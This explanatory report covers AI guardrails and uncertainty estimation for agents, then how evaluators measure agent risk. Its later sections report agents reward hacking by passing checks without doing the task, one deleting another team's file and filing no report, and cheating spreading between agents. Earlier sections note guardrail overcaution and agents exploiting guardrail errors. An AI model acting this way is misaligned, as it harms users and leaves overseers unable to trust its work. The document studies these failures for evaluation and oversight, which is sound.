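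Even perfect knowledge didn't prevent explosions under the 10% limit, because small risks add up. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, about 93% of games would have one within 25 rounds.

The experiment gives stronger evidence of the bounds' drawbacks than of their benefits. With middling values of *α*, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and lower rewards and sometimes the reverse. The guarantee requires an *α* below about 0.1% in this game, because the true list starts with a weight of only 1 in 1,024. At larger values, the estimate still exceeded the true risk much more often than the theory promised. But for actions with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large *α* usually made the estimate too low, which is the most dangerous kind of error.

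### Two risks of 1% under the bound

The bound gives very different results for the two versions of the migration. On the bad network, every theory the agent considers gives a 1% chance of losing the data, so the highest figure is 1%. With the unchecked backup, one theory has a weight of 99% and gives a 0% chance of loss, while the other has a weight of 1% and gives a 100% chance. If *α* is no more than 1%, both theories count as plausible and the highest figure is 100%. The cautious theory also gives 100%, since the only alternative predicts no harm. In the driver version, both methods give 5.5%.

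A guardrail with a 5% limit would therefore allow the migration on the bad network and block the one with the unchecked backup, although their average risks are equal. The 95th percentile of risk, by contrast, made the backup version look safer.

Blocking the migration in the backup version makes sense if the agent can then check for a backup. If it finds one, the theory that predicted harm is ruled out, the highest estimated probability of harm drops to 0%, and the migration can proceed. If nobody can check, the guardrail blocks an action worth $1,970 on average. An owner who could never recover from losing the data might accept that, but an owner with hundreds of separate, unimportant databases probably shouldn't.

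### Systems that withhold answers

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a guardrail from a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories and weight them by their simplicity and fit with the evidence. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories.

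To vet another AI system's output, the Scientist AI would list the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. It would then estimate the probability that the output breaks the rule under at least one of them, and reject the output if that probability is too high. The task might then go to a simpler system with tighter restrictions, or to a person.

The proposal combines two levels of caution. In this procedure, one plausible interpretation may be enough to block an action, but elsewhere Bengio and colleagues recommend averaging. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the system should report the average probability of harm instead of arbitrarily choosing one. Suppose a rule forbids deleting customer data, and there is a 10% chance that its author meant to include server logs. Deleting the logs would certainly break the rule under that interpretation, but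 the average probability of breaking the intended rule is only 10%. A developer would have to decide whether to compare 100% or 10% with the limit.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss systems with too little computing power to consider every theory. They compare such a system to a person with poor eyesight who searches for mountains using an altimeter and can never be sure of having found them all. They suggest starting the system with every existing scientific theory, so that it at least doesn't miss an idea people have already had. If its estimate of harm is imprecise, they would put a confidence interval around the estimate and use a stricter limit.

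A more formal version followed in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a guardrail that compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it releases nothing. It measures the difference in log-odds:

score = ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)]

Here *p*₁ is the probability of harm after releasing the answer and *p*₀ is the probability after withholding it. The guardrail counts a negative score as zero and withholds the answer if the score reaches a chosen limit. Because the score uses log-odds, it is very sensitive to increases in the probability of rare harms. A rise from 0.01% to 1% scores 4.6, while a rise from 50% to 60% scores only 0.4, although the second rise is about ten times larger in percentage points.

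Unlike the 2024 bound, this guardrail averages the chance of harm over theories. If the chance of losing the data is 0.01% when the agent does nothing and averages 1% when it runs the migration, the score is 4.6 for both the bad network and the unchecked backup. Ignorance makes the guardrail stricter only by raising the average.

The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The probability of this is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar overall error, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because severe harm would take many coordinated errors, which few predictors would make by accident. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects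 of its answers. They acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

They use a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how small *R* might be. The chatbot could do severe harm only if the guardrail made 100 errors for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't rely on independence, and the illustration probably shouldn't either, because a single misunderstanding of mental illness could cause all the errors.

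The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, which is the problem with the unchecked backup. Limiting the risk of each answer doesn't ensure that a long series of answers is safe, so Bengio and colleagues treat the total risk as a separate condition that developers must check or assume. The guardrail also depends on withholding being the safe option. An agent that stops halfway through a migration might leave the tables worse off than if it had finished.

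### What the extra caution costs

The most obvious drawback of extra caution is that it can block useful actions. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories may fit any amount of evidence and still predict that harmless actions are harmful. A guardrail that always adopts the highest estimate could block those actions forever. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent, but leave open how to limit the overcaution. They also note that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates, in which case the guardrail could block harmless actions while letting some dangerous ones through.

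The result also depends on how an evaluator divides possibilities into theories. The evaluator could use a single theory in which a random 1% of databases have no backup. That theory gives a 1% chance of harm, so the highest figure falls from 100% to 1% even though nobody has learned anything. The evaluator could instead split "no backup" into a hundred specific explanations, such as an expired subscription or a full disk, each with a weight of 0.01%. If *α* is 0.05%, none of them is plausible enough to keep, and the highest figure is 0%.

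Splitting the theories this way gives the true explanation much less starting weight, so the analyst would have to lower *α* to preserve the guarantee. But a lower *α* also admits more far-fetched theories about everything else. The average stays at 1% however the analyst divides the possibilities, the same advantage it had over percentiles in earthquake studies. A worst-case figure can't be interpreted without the list of theories and the cutoff, so anyone who uses one has to publish both with it.

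The most serious weakness is that both bounds assume the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two theories, for instance that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. As the tosses continue, the learner becomes almost certain of one theory, then almost certain of the other, and never stops switching. If one theory implied that an action was safe and the other that it was dangerous, a guardrail based on the theory the learner rates more probable would keep switching between allowing and blocking the action.

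When observations are independent, the weight gathers on the listed theories closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary events well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. If an agent has never considered that the script might empty the tables before refilling them, the migration is fairly safe under all its theories, so its highest estimate of the risk can be as wrong as its average.

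## Measuring randomness and ignorance with ensembles and language models

Worst-case limits, nested simulations and value-of-information calculations all start from a list of possible failure rates and their weights. The migration example supplied those weights, but a neural network usually outputs a single number, such as a 1% chance of harm. Its developers then have to work out how much of that risk comes from randomness and how much from ignorance. The most common method is to train an ensemble of models and compare their predictions. If every model predicts 1%, the method attributes the risk to randomness, and if they disagree, it attributes part of the risk to ignorance.

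### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, it is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. A 1% chance of harm has 0.081 bits.

Suppose an ensemble has *M* models, and model *m* predicts harm with probability *p*ₘ. Imagine picking a model at random and then drawing an outcome from its prediction. Someone could learn which model it was and then the outcome, or the other way round, and the total amount to learn is the same:

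H(model) + H(outcome | model) = H(outcome) + H(model | outcome)

The bar means "once the second thing is known". Rearranging gives:

H(outcome) − H(outcome | model) = H(model) − H(model | outcome)

Both sides equal the mutual information, *I*. The left side is how much knowing the right model would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, and the right side is how much seeing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about the model. Since the entropy of the outcome is the entropy of the average prediction, *p̄*, the left side can be written as:

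H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ H(*p*ₘ) + *I*

The total uncertainty is therefore the average entropy of the individual models plus the mutual information. Researchers usually treat the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, because the average entropy would remain even if someone knew which model was right.

Here is the split for three ensembles of a hundred models, whose predictions match the three versions of the migration:

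| Predictions of harm | Average | Total (bits) | Randomness | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 models predict 1% (network) | 1% | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 90 predict 0.5%, 10 predict 5.5% (driver) | 1% | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 1 predicts 100%, 99 predict 0% (backup) | 1% | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 |

In the driver version, only about 11% of the uncertainty counts as ignorance, because someone who knew the driver would still be unsure how the migration would end.

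Ignorance can be harmful even when its score is low. For the migration tool whose unknown failure rate had a Beta(1, 99) distribution, the formula gives 0.075 bits of randomness and only 0.006 bits of ignorance, yet that ignorance made five or more failures in a hundred migrations about ten times as likely. The formula measures uncertainty about a single outcome, so it doesn't show how ignorance of a shared failure rate affects many outcomes together.

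### From one score to two

Ensembles of neural networks first became popular as a way to measure total uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained the same network several times, with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order each time, and averaged the predictions. They recommended five networks by default. They trained each network on the whole training set because giving each one a random resample made the results worse. The averaged predictions became less certain on examples unlike the training data.

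Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, separated the two kinds of uncertainty with a single network. They randomly switched off parts of it on each of *T* runs, so that it gave slightly different predictions. On run *t*, the network output both a prediction, *ŷ*ₜ, and an estimate of the noise around it, *σ̂*ₜ². They then split the variance instead of the entropy:

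total variance ≈ variance of the *ŷ*ₜ + average of the *σ̂*ₜ²

The variance between runs represents ignorance, and the average noise represents randomness. In street scenes, the noise was high along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. Ignorance was high in parts of the scene that were difficult for the network, including a footpath it failed to recognise. Kendall and Gal argued that the noise estimate is more useful when training data are plentiful, because the data remove most of the ignorance. But they found that the noise estimate alone could not identify images unlike those in the training set.

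*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives both the entropy split and the variance split for networks that can represent complicated noise. It also uses the entropy split to choose training data. Because mutual information is symmetric, the cases with the highest ignorance score are also those whose outcomes should most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

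They tested this on three artificial problems over 150 rounds of data collection. In one, a simulation called "wet-chicken", a paddler drifts toward a waterfall and goes back to the start after falling. Choosing data by ignorance gave a test score of 1.18 on this problem, compared with 0.57 for choosing by total uncertainty (higher is better). It also helped on a problem with uneven noise (−1.79 against −1.92). On the third problem, ignorance and total uncertainty were high in the same places, and choosing by ignorance made almost no difference.

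The entropy and variance splits can give different values for how much of the uncertainty is ignorance. In the driver version of the migration, ignorance makes up about 2% of the uncertainty under the variance split and 11% under the entropy split. Nothing in the migration itself determines which percentage is correct.

### What an ensemble can miss

A small ensemble can easily miss a rare but alarming possibility. Suppose 1% of the models that fit the training data predict that harm is certain, and the rest predict no harm. If training picks models at random from this group, an ensemble of five has a 95% chance of containing none that predict harm, in which case its estimates of risk and ignorance are both zero. If it does contain one, the average risk is at least 20%. Developers would need about 300 models for a 95% chance of including at least one that predicts harm. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues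 (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that most ensembles have only five to ten networks because training each one takes a lot of compute, so they leave out some less probable possibilities.

A larger ensemble doesn't help if none of its models has the missing fact. Suppose developers train a hundred models on logs from a million servers, 1% of which had no backup. For a new server whose settings nobody has read, all the models should predict a risk of about 1%. The formula then attributes the whole risk to randomness, as it does for the bad network. It would produce the backup row of the table only if each model treated this server as definitely having or definitely lacking a backup, and nothing in the logs justifies that. An agent that relied on the split would therefore treat its risk as irreducible and not check for a backup.

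### Two models that disagree completely

Even with unlimited models, disagreement may not be the right measure of ignorance. Suppose a learner has ruled out every failure rate except 0% and 100%, and assigns equal probability to those two. The entropy formula gives no randomness and 1 bit of ignorance, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome.

A learner with no data considers every rate between 0% and 100% equally plausible. Its total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but the formula now splits it into 0.72 bits of randomness and 0.28 bits of ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues object that this learner should have the highest ignorance score. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than lack of knowledge.

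Kirchhof and colleagues use the learner with two remaining possibilities to show how far definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. This learner has as much ignorance as possible if ignorance means disagreement between plausible models, but almost none if it means the number of models that remain plausible. Other researchers measure ignorance by how far a new case lies from the training data, which could give either result.

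Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the "almost none" answer to a set of rules that Wimmer and colleagues proposed for any good measure, but the rules don't imply it. One rule requires that ignorance not fall when a belief becomes more spread out around the same average. A belief split evenly between 0% and 100% has the same average as one spread uniformly over all rates but is more spread out, so it must have at least as much ignorance. The definitions do conflict, but the conflict comes from counting models rather than from these rules.

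The choice depends on what the score is for. An agent deciding whether to look for a backup should care about disagreement, because the two possibilities call for opposite actions and one command would show which is true. A developer checking whether a model has seen enough databases may care more about how many explanations the data have ruled out.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. A learner with no data should arguably have both maximum total uncertainty and maximum ignorance. If both maximums are 1 bit, the formula puts randomness at zero, even if the outcome is a fair coin toss. A learner that is ignorant about a process also doesn't know how random it is, so subtracting ignorance from the total gives at best a lower limit on the true randomness.

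Their experiments confirmed that the randomness score changes with the learner's knowledge. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available examples. In three of four cases, the score started high and fell as the examples increased, whereas a measure of a fixed property of the images should have approached its final value from below. Shrinking the images to 3 × 3 pixels raised the randomness score for most classifiers, as it should, but their ignorance scores stayed very low even as their accuracy collapsed.

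### Testing whether the scores separate

If the two scores measure different things, some images should have a high randomness score and a low ignorance score, and others the reverse. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, looked for this pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They started each method from the same pretrained network and trained it for 50 passes through the images, with five random seeds. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, produced a set of possible predictions to which the entropy formula applies.

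They compared the scores by rank correlation, which is 1 if both scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Kirchhof and colleagues give the range as 0.8 to 0.999. The Bregman decomposition, a different way of splitting the uncertainty, produced similarly high correlations.

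Randomness and ignorance can be correlated even though they are different quantities. Ambiguous photographs, for example, are rarer in ImageNet, so a classifier should be both less certain and less well informed about them. Mucsányi and colleagues used disagreement between human labellers as a measure of true ambiguity and estimated that this effect accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Any correlation above that must come from the methods. Some of it may be arithmetic, because neither component can exceed the total uncertainty, which is small whenever the average prediction is close to 0% or 100%.

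The best alternative tested combined the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image lies from the training images, with the ordinary uncertainty of a single classifier. The correlation between the two was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted images and had almost no relation to human disagreement, as a measure of ignorance should.

That success is less impressive because the researchers had tuned the Mahalanobis method on the same kinds and strength of corruption used to test it. Its advantage disappeared when they made the corruption stronger. Measuring randomness also remained difficult, and almost all methods' estimates correlated with human disagreement at between 0.37 and 0.46.

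Total uncertainty was much more reliable. When the classifiers declined to answer the most uncertain cases, nearly every method did well, and few did better than a single ordinary network. A developer who only needs an agent to abstain when it is likely to be wrong may therefore not need to split its uncertainty into randomness and ignorance. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a practical compromise in which the system abstains if one score shows that the case is too unfamiliar or another shows that the prediction is too uncertain.

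Both datasets involve classifying pictures, and the networks were trained on plenty of examples. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ignorance may behave differently when training data are scarce. They also found that methods often ranked differently on the two datasets, so an agent's developer would need to test a method on the agent's own tasks.

### What more data would really remove

Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that mutual information is only an estimate of it, and often a poor one.

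The learner who considers all failure rates equally plausible shows why. The formula gives 0.28 bits of ignorance, which is the average reduction in uncertainty that endless data would bring, taken over all the rates the learner considers possible. The actual reduction would be 0.92 bits if the true rate is 1%, since uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.081 bits, but zero if the true rate is 50%. The learner can't know how far 0.28 is from the actual reduction without knowing the true rate.

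Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this error with models simple enough for exact calculation, trained on between 1 and 1,000 observations. The estimates were poor when the models had little data, because the calculation relies on the model to simulate its future data, but they improved as the models learned the true process. This is a problem for safety, because people most want to measure ignorance when they have little data. In some earlier experiments by other researchers, assuming that more data would remove all the uncertainty would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

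Mutual information still works well for choosing training data, as Depeweg and colleagues had found. In the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, it led to better models than total uncertainty did, even though total uncertainty better estimated the long-run reduction. Their explanation is that someone who chooses data one example at a time needs to know how much the model will learn from the next example, not from infinitely many. Mutual information tracked this short-run gain more closely in their simple models. They don't claim that this holds everywhere, and they note that choosing data to improve particular predictions can work better than choosing data to learn about parameters in general.

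### Uncertainty measured by expected loss

Their proposed replacement starts with a decision. Let ℓ(*a*, *z*) be the loss from taking action *a* when the outcome is *z*. The uncertainty in a belief *p* is the expected loss from the best available action:

*h*(*p*) = min_*a* E_*p*[ℓ(*a*, *z*)]

The older measures, variance and entropy, are special cases of *h*. If the action is to state a number and the loss is the squared error, *h* is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, *h* is the entropy. Entropy is therefore the right measure for a forecaster scored with that loss, but an agent about to run a migration faces different losses.

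The reducible part of the uncertainty is the expected fall in *h* after new data arrive:

reducible part = *h*(belief now) − E[*h*(belief after the data)]

This requires stating which data will arrive and how the agent will learn from them. To apply it to the migration, suppose again that success is worth $3,000 and failure costs $100,000. The loss is then $100,000 for running a migration that fails and $3,000 for refusing one that would have succeeded. In all three versions, the expected loss is $1,000 for running the migration and $2,970 for refusing it.

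| Version | Expected loss now | Expected loss after looking up the missing fact | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Driver | $1,000 | $733.50 | $266.50 |
| Backup | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

By this measure, ignorance accounts for about 27% of the uncertainty in the driver version, compared with 11% by entropy and 2% by variance. The figure is higher because the agent should refuse to run the migration with the older driver, so learning the version can prevent a bad decision. If failure cost only $10,000, the agent should run the migration with either driver, and the reducible part would be zero, but the entropy and variance splits would not change.

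For a single lookup, this measure is again the value of information. Its advantage is that it applies to any learning method, with or without an ensemble.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to specify the losses and predict the data. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate the effect of infinite data in practice, and recommend estimating the effect of a realistic amount. Even that estimate usually depends on the model's own forecasts. An agent that wrongly believes only one database in 10,000 lacks a backup would value the check at $10 instead of $1,000. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore want developers to test predictions against outside evidence before trusting them.

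### Language models without an ensemble

The entropy formula measures ignorance by how much models disagree, so with a single language model it counts all uncertainty as randomness. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that, in general, using only one probability distribution amounts to assuming that distribution is exactly right, which makes epistemic uncertainty zero. If a language model gives a 1% chance of losing the data, the formula returns 0.081 bits of randomness whether the danger is a bad network or a missing backup.

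Developers could train several large models from scratch, but this is usually too expensive. Researchers instead vary something easier to change, such as a small part of the model or the wording of the question.

| Substitute | What varies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter ensemble | A small set of added weights | Access to the weights and repeated fine-tuning |
| Clarified questions | The details added to the question | Only the model's answers |
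| Iterative prompting | The earlier answers shown to the model | Only the model's answers |
| Probe of internal states | Nothing; the probe reads one model | Access to internal states, and usually a larger model for training |

An adapter is a small set of weights that developers add to a language model and train while leaving the rest unchanged. In the common low-rank form, a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 weights might need an adapter with 0.4% as many. Training several adapters from different random starts gives an ensemble with much less compute than training several full models. The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) still classes this approach as computationally demanding compared with methods that only sample answers, and it lists calibration as the standard test for adapter ensembles. Good calibration would show that the total uncertainty is about right,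 but not that the ensemble separates ignorance from randomness. Because all the adapters share the original model, they may also give the same confident wrong answer when that model has learned something incorrectly.

### Clarified questions

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tried to build an ensemble from prompts. They gave ChatGPT different sets of worked examples before the same question and treated the results as predictions from different models. They tested this on questions from AmbigQA, which contains both ambiguous and clear ones. The randomness score should have been much higher for the ambiguous questions, but the scores for the two groups barely differed.

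They then varied the meaning of the question instead. For "Who is the president of this country?", the language model generates possible clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and answers the question under each one. The entropy formula applies as before, with clarifications in place of models:

H(average answer) = average H(answer given a clarification) + *I*(answer; clarification)

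Suppose a question asks for the president without naming the country, four countries are equally plausible, and the model assigns probability 1 to the correct president of each. The total uncertainty is 2 bits, all from disagreement between clarifications. If the question names the country but the model assigns equal probability to four people, the total is again 2 bits, but there is nothing to clarify, so all of it remains in the average entropy.

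Hou and colleagues call the disagreement aleatoric, though mutual information is usually labeled epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* points out that Hou and colleagues also recommend asking the user to clarify, which would reduce the disagreement. The measurement is the same under either name, and it detected ambiguous questions better than total uncertainty did.

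The same paper generalises the method to any context that might be missing from the prompt, including retrieved facts, instructions or examples. A developer can vary this context and measure how much the answer changes. Which uncertainty counts as epistemic then depends on what the agent could find out. This can reveal the agent's ignorance about the unchecked backup, which an ensemble trained on server logs could not do. A model that predicts a 1% risk overall should predict about 0% if the developer adds to the prompt that a recent backup exists, and about 100% if they add that none does. The formula would then correctly attribute the risk to ignorance.

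The model still has to generate the possibility of a missing backup and give it a sensible weight. If it generates ten clarifications at random, each with a 1% chance of mentioning a missing backup, there is a 90% chance that none will. For rare dangers, a developer would do better to supply a list of facts to vary and estimate their probabilities separately. Models may also have difficulty recognising what is missing. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which the best model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones only 57% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Current models are far more capable, but in the clarification experiment described earlier, even asking agents to score their doubt about a request separately gave uneven results.

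### Repeating the question

Asking a language model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, but not why. Its answers to "Name a city in France" may vary because many answers are correct, but ten different answers to "Who designed this bridge?" suggest that the model lacks the information.

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), which studies epistemic uncertainty in question answering, cites a method by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) that tries to distinguish a model that knows several correct answers from one that is guessing. The method puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt and asks the question again. If the model knows that several answers are correct, seeing one of them should not much change the probabilities of the others. If it is guessing, an earlier answer is likely to sway it.

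We can score a model's ignorance by how strongly its successive answers depend on each other. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. If its second answer is independent of the first, their mutual information is zero. If it repeats the first answer 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. De Finetti's observer revealed ignorance in the same way, by worrying more about the next migration after seeing one fail.

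The comparison is imperfect because the earlier answer came from the model itself and contains no new evidence. A model might also repeat an answer because its training encourages it to follow the prompt, or ignore a correct answer because it strongly favors a wrong one. The score therefore reflects how easily a prompt changes the model's answer as well as the model's ignorance.

### Reading ignorance from internal states

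In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues looked for signs of ignorance inside the model. They needed examples where they knew the source of the uncertainty, so they used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model is unsure of the next word and the larger model is confident, the small model's uncertainty probably comes from ignorance. If both are unsure, the text may be unpredictable at that point.

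Ahdritz and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that take a weighted sum of the small model's internal values, while keeping that model's own weights fixed. The probes accurately predicted where the larger model would be more confident, and probes trained on one kind of text also worked on others. A second method, which needed no labelled examples, did better than chance. They interpret these results as evidence that language models naturally represent different types of uncertainty internally.

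This is encouraging because a probe adds almost nothing to the time an agent takes to answer. But the probe has learned to detect knowledge that a larger model would have. If neither model can answer a question, the training labels mark the answer as unpredictable, even if an expert could give it immediately. The larger model is no better than the smaller one at determining whether a particular company backed up its database last night, so a probe trained this way could classify uncertainty about the backup as randomness. The probe would be better suited to deciding when an agent should pass a question to a more capable model.

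### A comparison from 2026

Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods for measuring uncertainty on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The tests covered trivia, school mathematics and programming, both with and without written reasoning. Deg and EigV, the best methods overall, generate several answers and measure how similar they are in meaning. Deg scores how closely each answer agrees with the others, while EigV estimates how many distinct groups of answers there are. The methods' ranking changed with the type of task and with whether the model reasoned before answering.

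These results support sampling several answers as a measure of total uncertainty. They don't show whether a method can separate randomness from ignorance, because trivia, school mathematics and programming problems have answers that somebody can check. When a model gets one wrong, the cause is almost always a lack of knowledge or skill. Testing that ability would also require questions whose answers are inherently unpredictable.

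Larger models also had lower uncertainty scores across the methods and openly available models that Ou and colleagues examined. That fits the idea that larger models know more, since the randomness in a question should not depend on which model answers it. But a lower score can also reflect overconfidence, so researchers have to check it against the model's accuracy.

Ou and colleagues think that two categories are too crude for language models. They trace uncertainty to four sources: the wording of the prompt, the model's weights, the probabilities it gives to the next word, and the procedure that picks a word. This division helps developers find faults. For example, if an agent's answers vary only because of the procedure that picks words, the developer can make that procedure less random. But rewording a prompt or fixing the random seed would not reveal whether a backup exists.

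An agent's uncertainty also changes as it works, and the confidence agents state at each step has not consistently beaten a forecast based on the step number alone. Most of the methods above assume a single question with a single answer. For a database migration, they would have to cover the commands, the tools and the state of the database, and somebody would have to decide which of these to vary.

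## What evaluators should report about an agent's risk

An evaluator can estimate an agent's failure rate by running many tests and counting the failures, without separating randomness from ignorance in any single answer. If an agent carries out 1,000 test migrations without a failure, its failure rate may still be above zero. An agent that ruins one database in 2,000 would pass all 1,000 tests about 61% of the time.

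Suppose also that, before the tests, the evaluator considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible (a uniform prior). After 1,000 successes, the distribution over failure rates is Beta(1, 1001), a beta distribution like the one for the new migration tool. The average risk is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%, and the 95th percentile is about 0.3%.

Customers then use the agent for 10,000 migrations. The table compares the evaluator, who doesn't know the true rate, with someone who treats the average as a known rate.

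| Next 10,000 migrations | Uncertain rate, averaging 0.1% | Rate treated as known, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| At least one failure | 91% | Over 99.99% |
| 30 or more failures | 6% | About 1 in 4 million |

As with the new migration tool, an uncertain failure rate makes both a clean record and a large number of failures more likely than a known rate with the same average. A reader who sees only "0.1%" can't tell whether the rate is known or uncertain.

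The estimate also depends on the prior, which is the starting belief about the failure rate. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts extra weight on rates near 0% and 100%. With the same 1,000 successes, it gives an average risk of about 0.05% and a 70% chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 migrations. An evaluator should publish the number of tests and failures so that readers can redo the calculation with a different prior. The prior matters less as the number of tests grows, but running enough tests may be impractical. With the uniform prior, an evaluator would need about 190,000 tests without a failure to estimate a 95% chance that all 10,000 migrations succeed.

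All of this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use, that someone notices every failure, and that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### More runs or more scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by passing the automatic check without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, it was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

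*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case that resembles the earlier example of the abandoned directory. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

An average of 8% can arise in very different ways. An agent might cheat in 8% of the runs of every scenario, or it might cheat every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. If the 25 scenarios are a random sample of a larger set, the variance of the measured rate is:

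Var(measured rate) = *τ*²/*S* + *w*/(*S* × *m*)

*S* is the number of scenarios and *m* is the number of runs of each. The agent's true rate *θ* varies between scenarios with variance *τ*², and *w* is the average of *θ*(1 − *θ*), which measures the randomness within scenarios. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical gap between the measured rate and the true average over the larger set.

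| How the agent cheats | 25 scenarios, 5 runs each | 25 scenarios, 500 runs each | 100 scenarios, 5 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 8% of runs of every scenario | 2.4 points | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Always in 8% of scenarios, never in the rest | 5.4 points | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

Running the same scenarios more times reduces only the second term of the formula. If the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, even a hundred times as many runs add no information, and the evaluator has to write new scenarios to learn more.

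Real agents can behave like the one in the second row. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments. Two environments accounted for most of its average rate of about 10%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on the same benchmark. Yet Faisal reports that both models scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus. The two sets of results are compatible because a cheating rate describes an agent in a particular set of scenarios. Quoting the rate as a fact about the agent alone assumes that the scenarios don't matter.

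The same problem affects the 1,000 clean migrations. If they consist of 25 scenarios with 40 runs each, and the agent always behaves the same way within a scenario, the evaluator has only 25 independent observations. For a new scenario of the same general kind, the average risk is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the 95th percentile is about 11%. According to Faisal, Gray Swan's 25 scenarios come from 11 environments. If an agent's behaviour depended only on the environment, the average risk after 11 clean results would be 7.7%, and the 95th percentile would be 22%.

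Resampling the runs shows how much the result depends on luck, and resampling the scenarios shows how much it depends on which ones the evaluator picked. Neither method adds situations the evaluator didn't think of, so these figures apply only to scenarios like the ones tested.

### When the agent has company

Agents increasingly work in teams, and testing an agent alone may not predict what it does among others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a teammate cheat, 94% also cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

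Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of other agents' attempts, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Suppose an evaluator measures the 2% rate for isolated agents exactly, and the rate for agents with a cheating neighbour is 44%. If one agent in a hundred has a cheating neighbour in real use, the overall rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 44%, or 2.4%. If half of them do, it is 23%. Further tests of isolated agents would not narrow that range, because it depends on how customers will arrange their agents.

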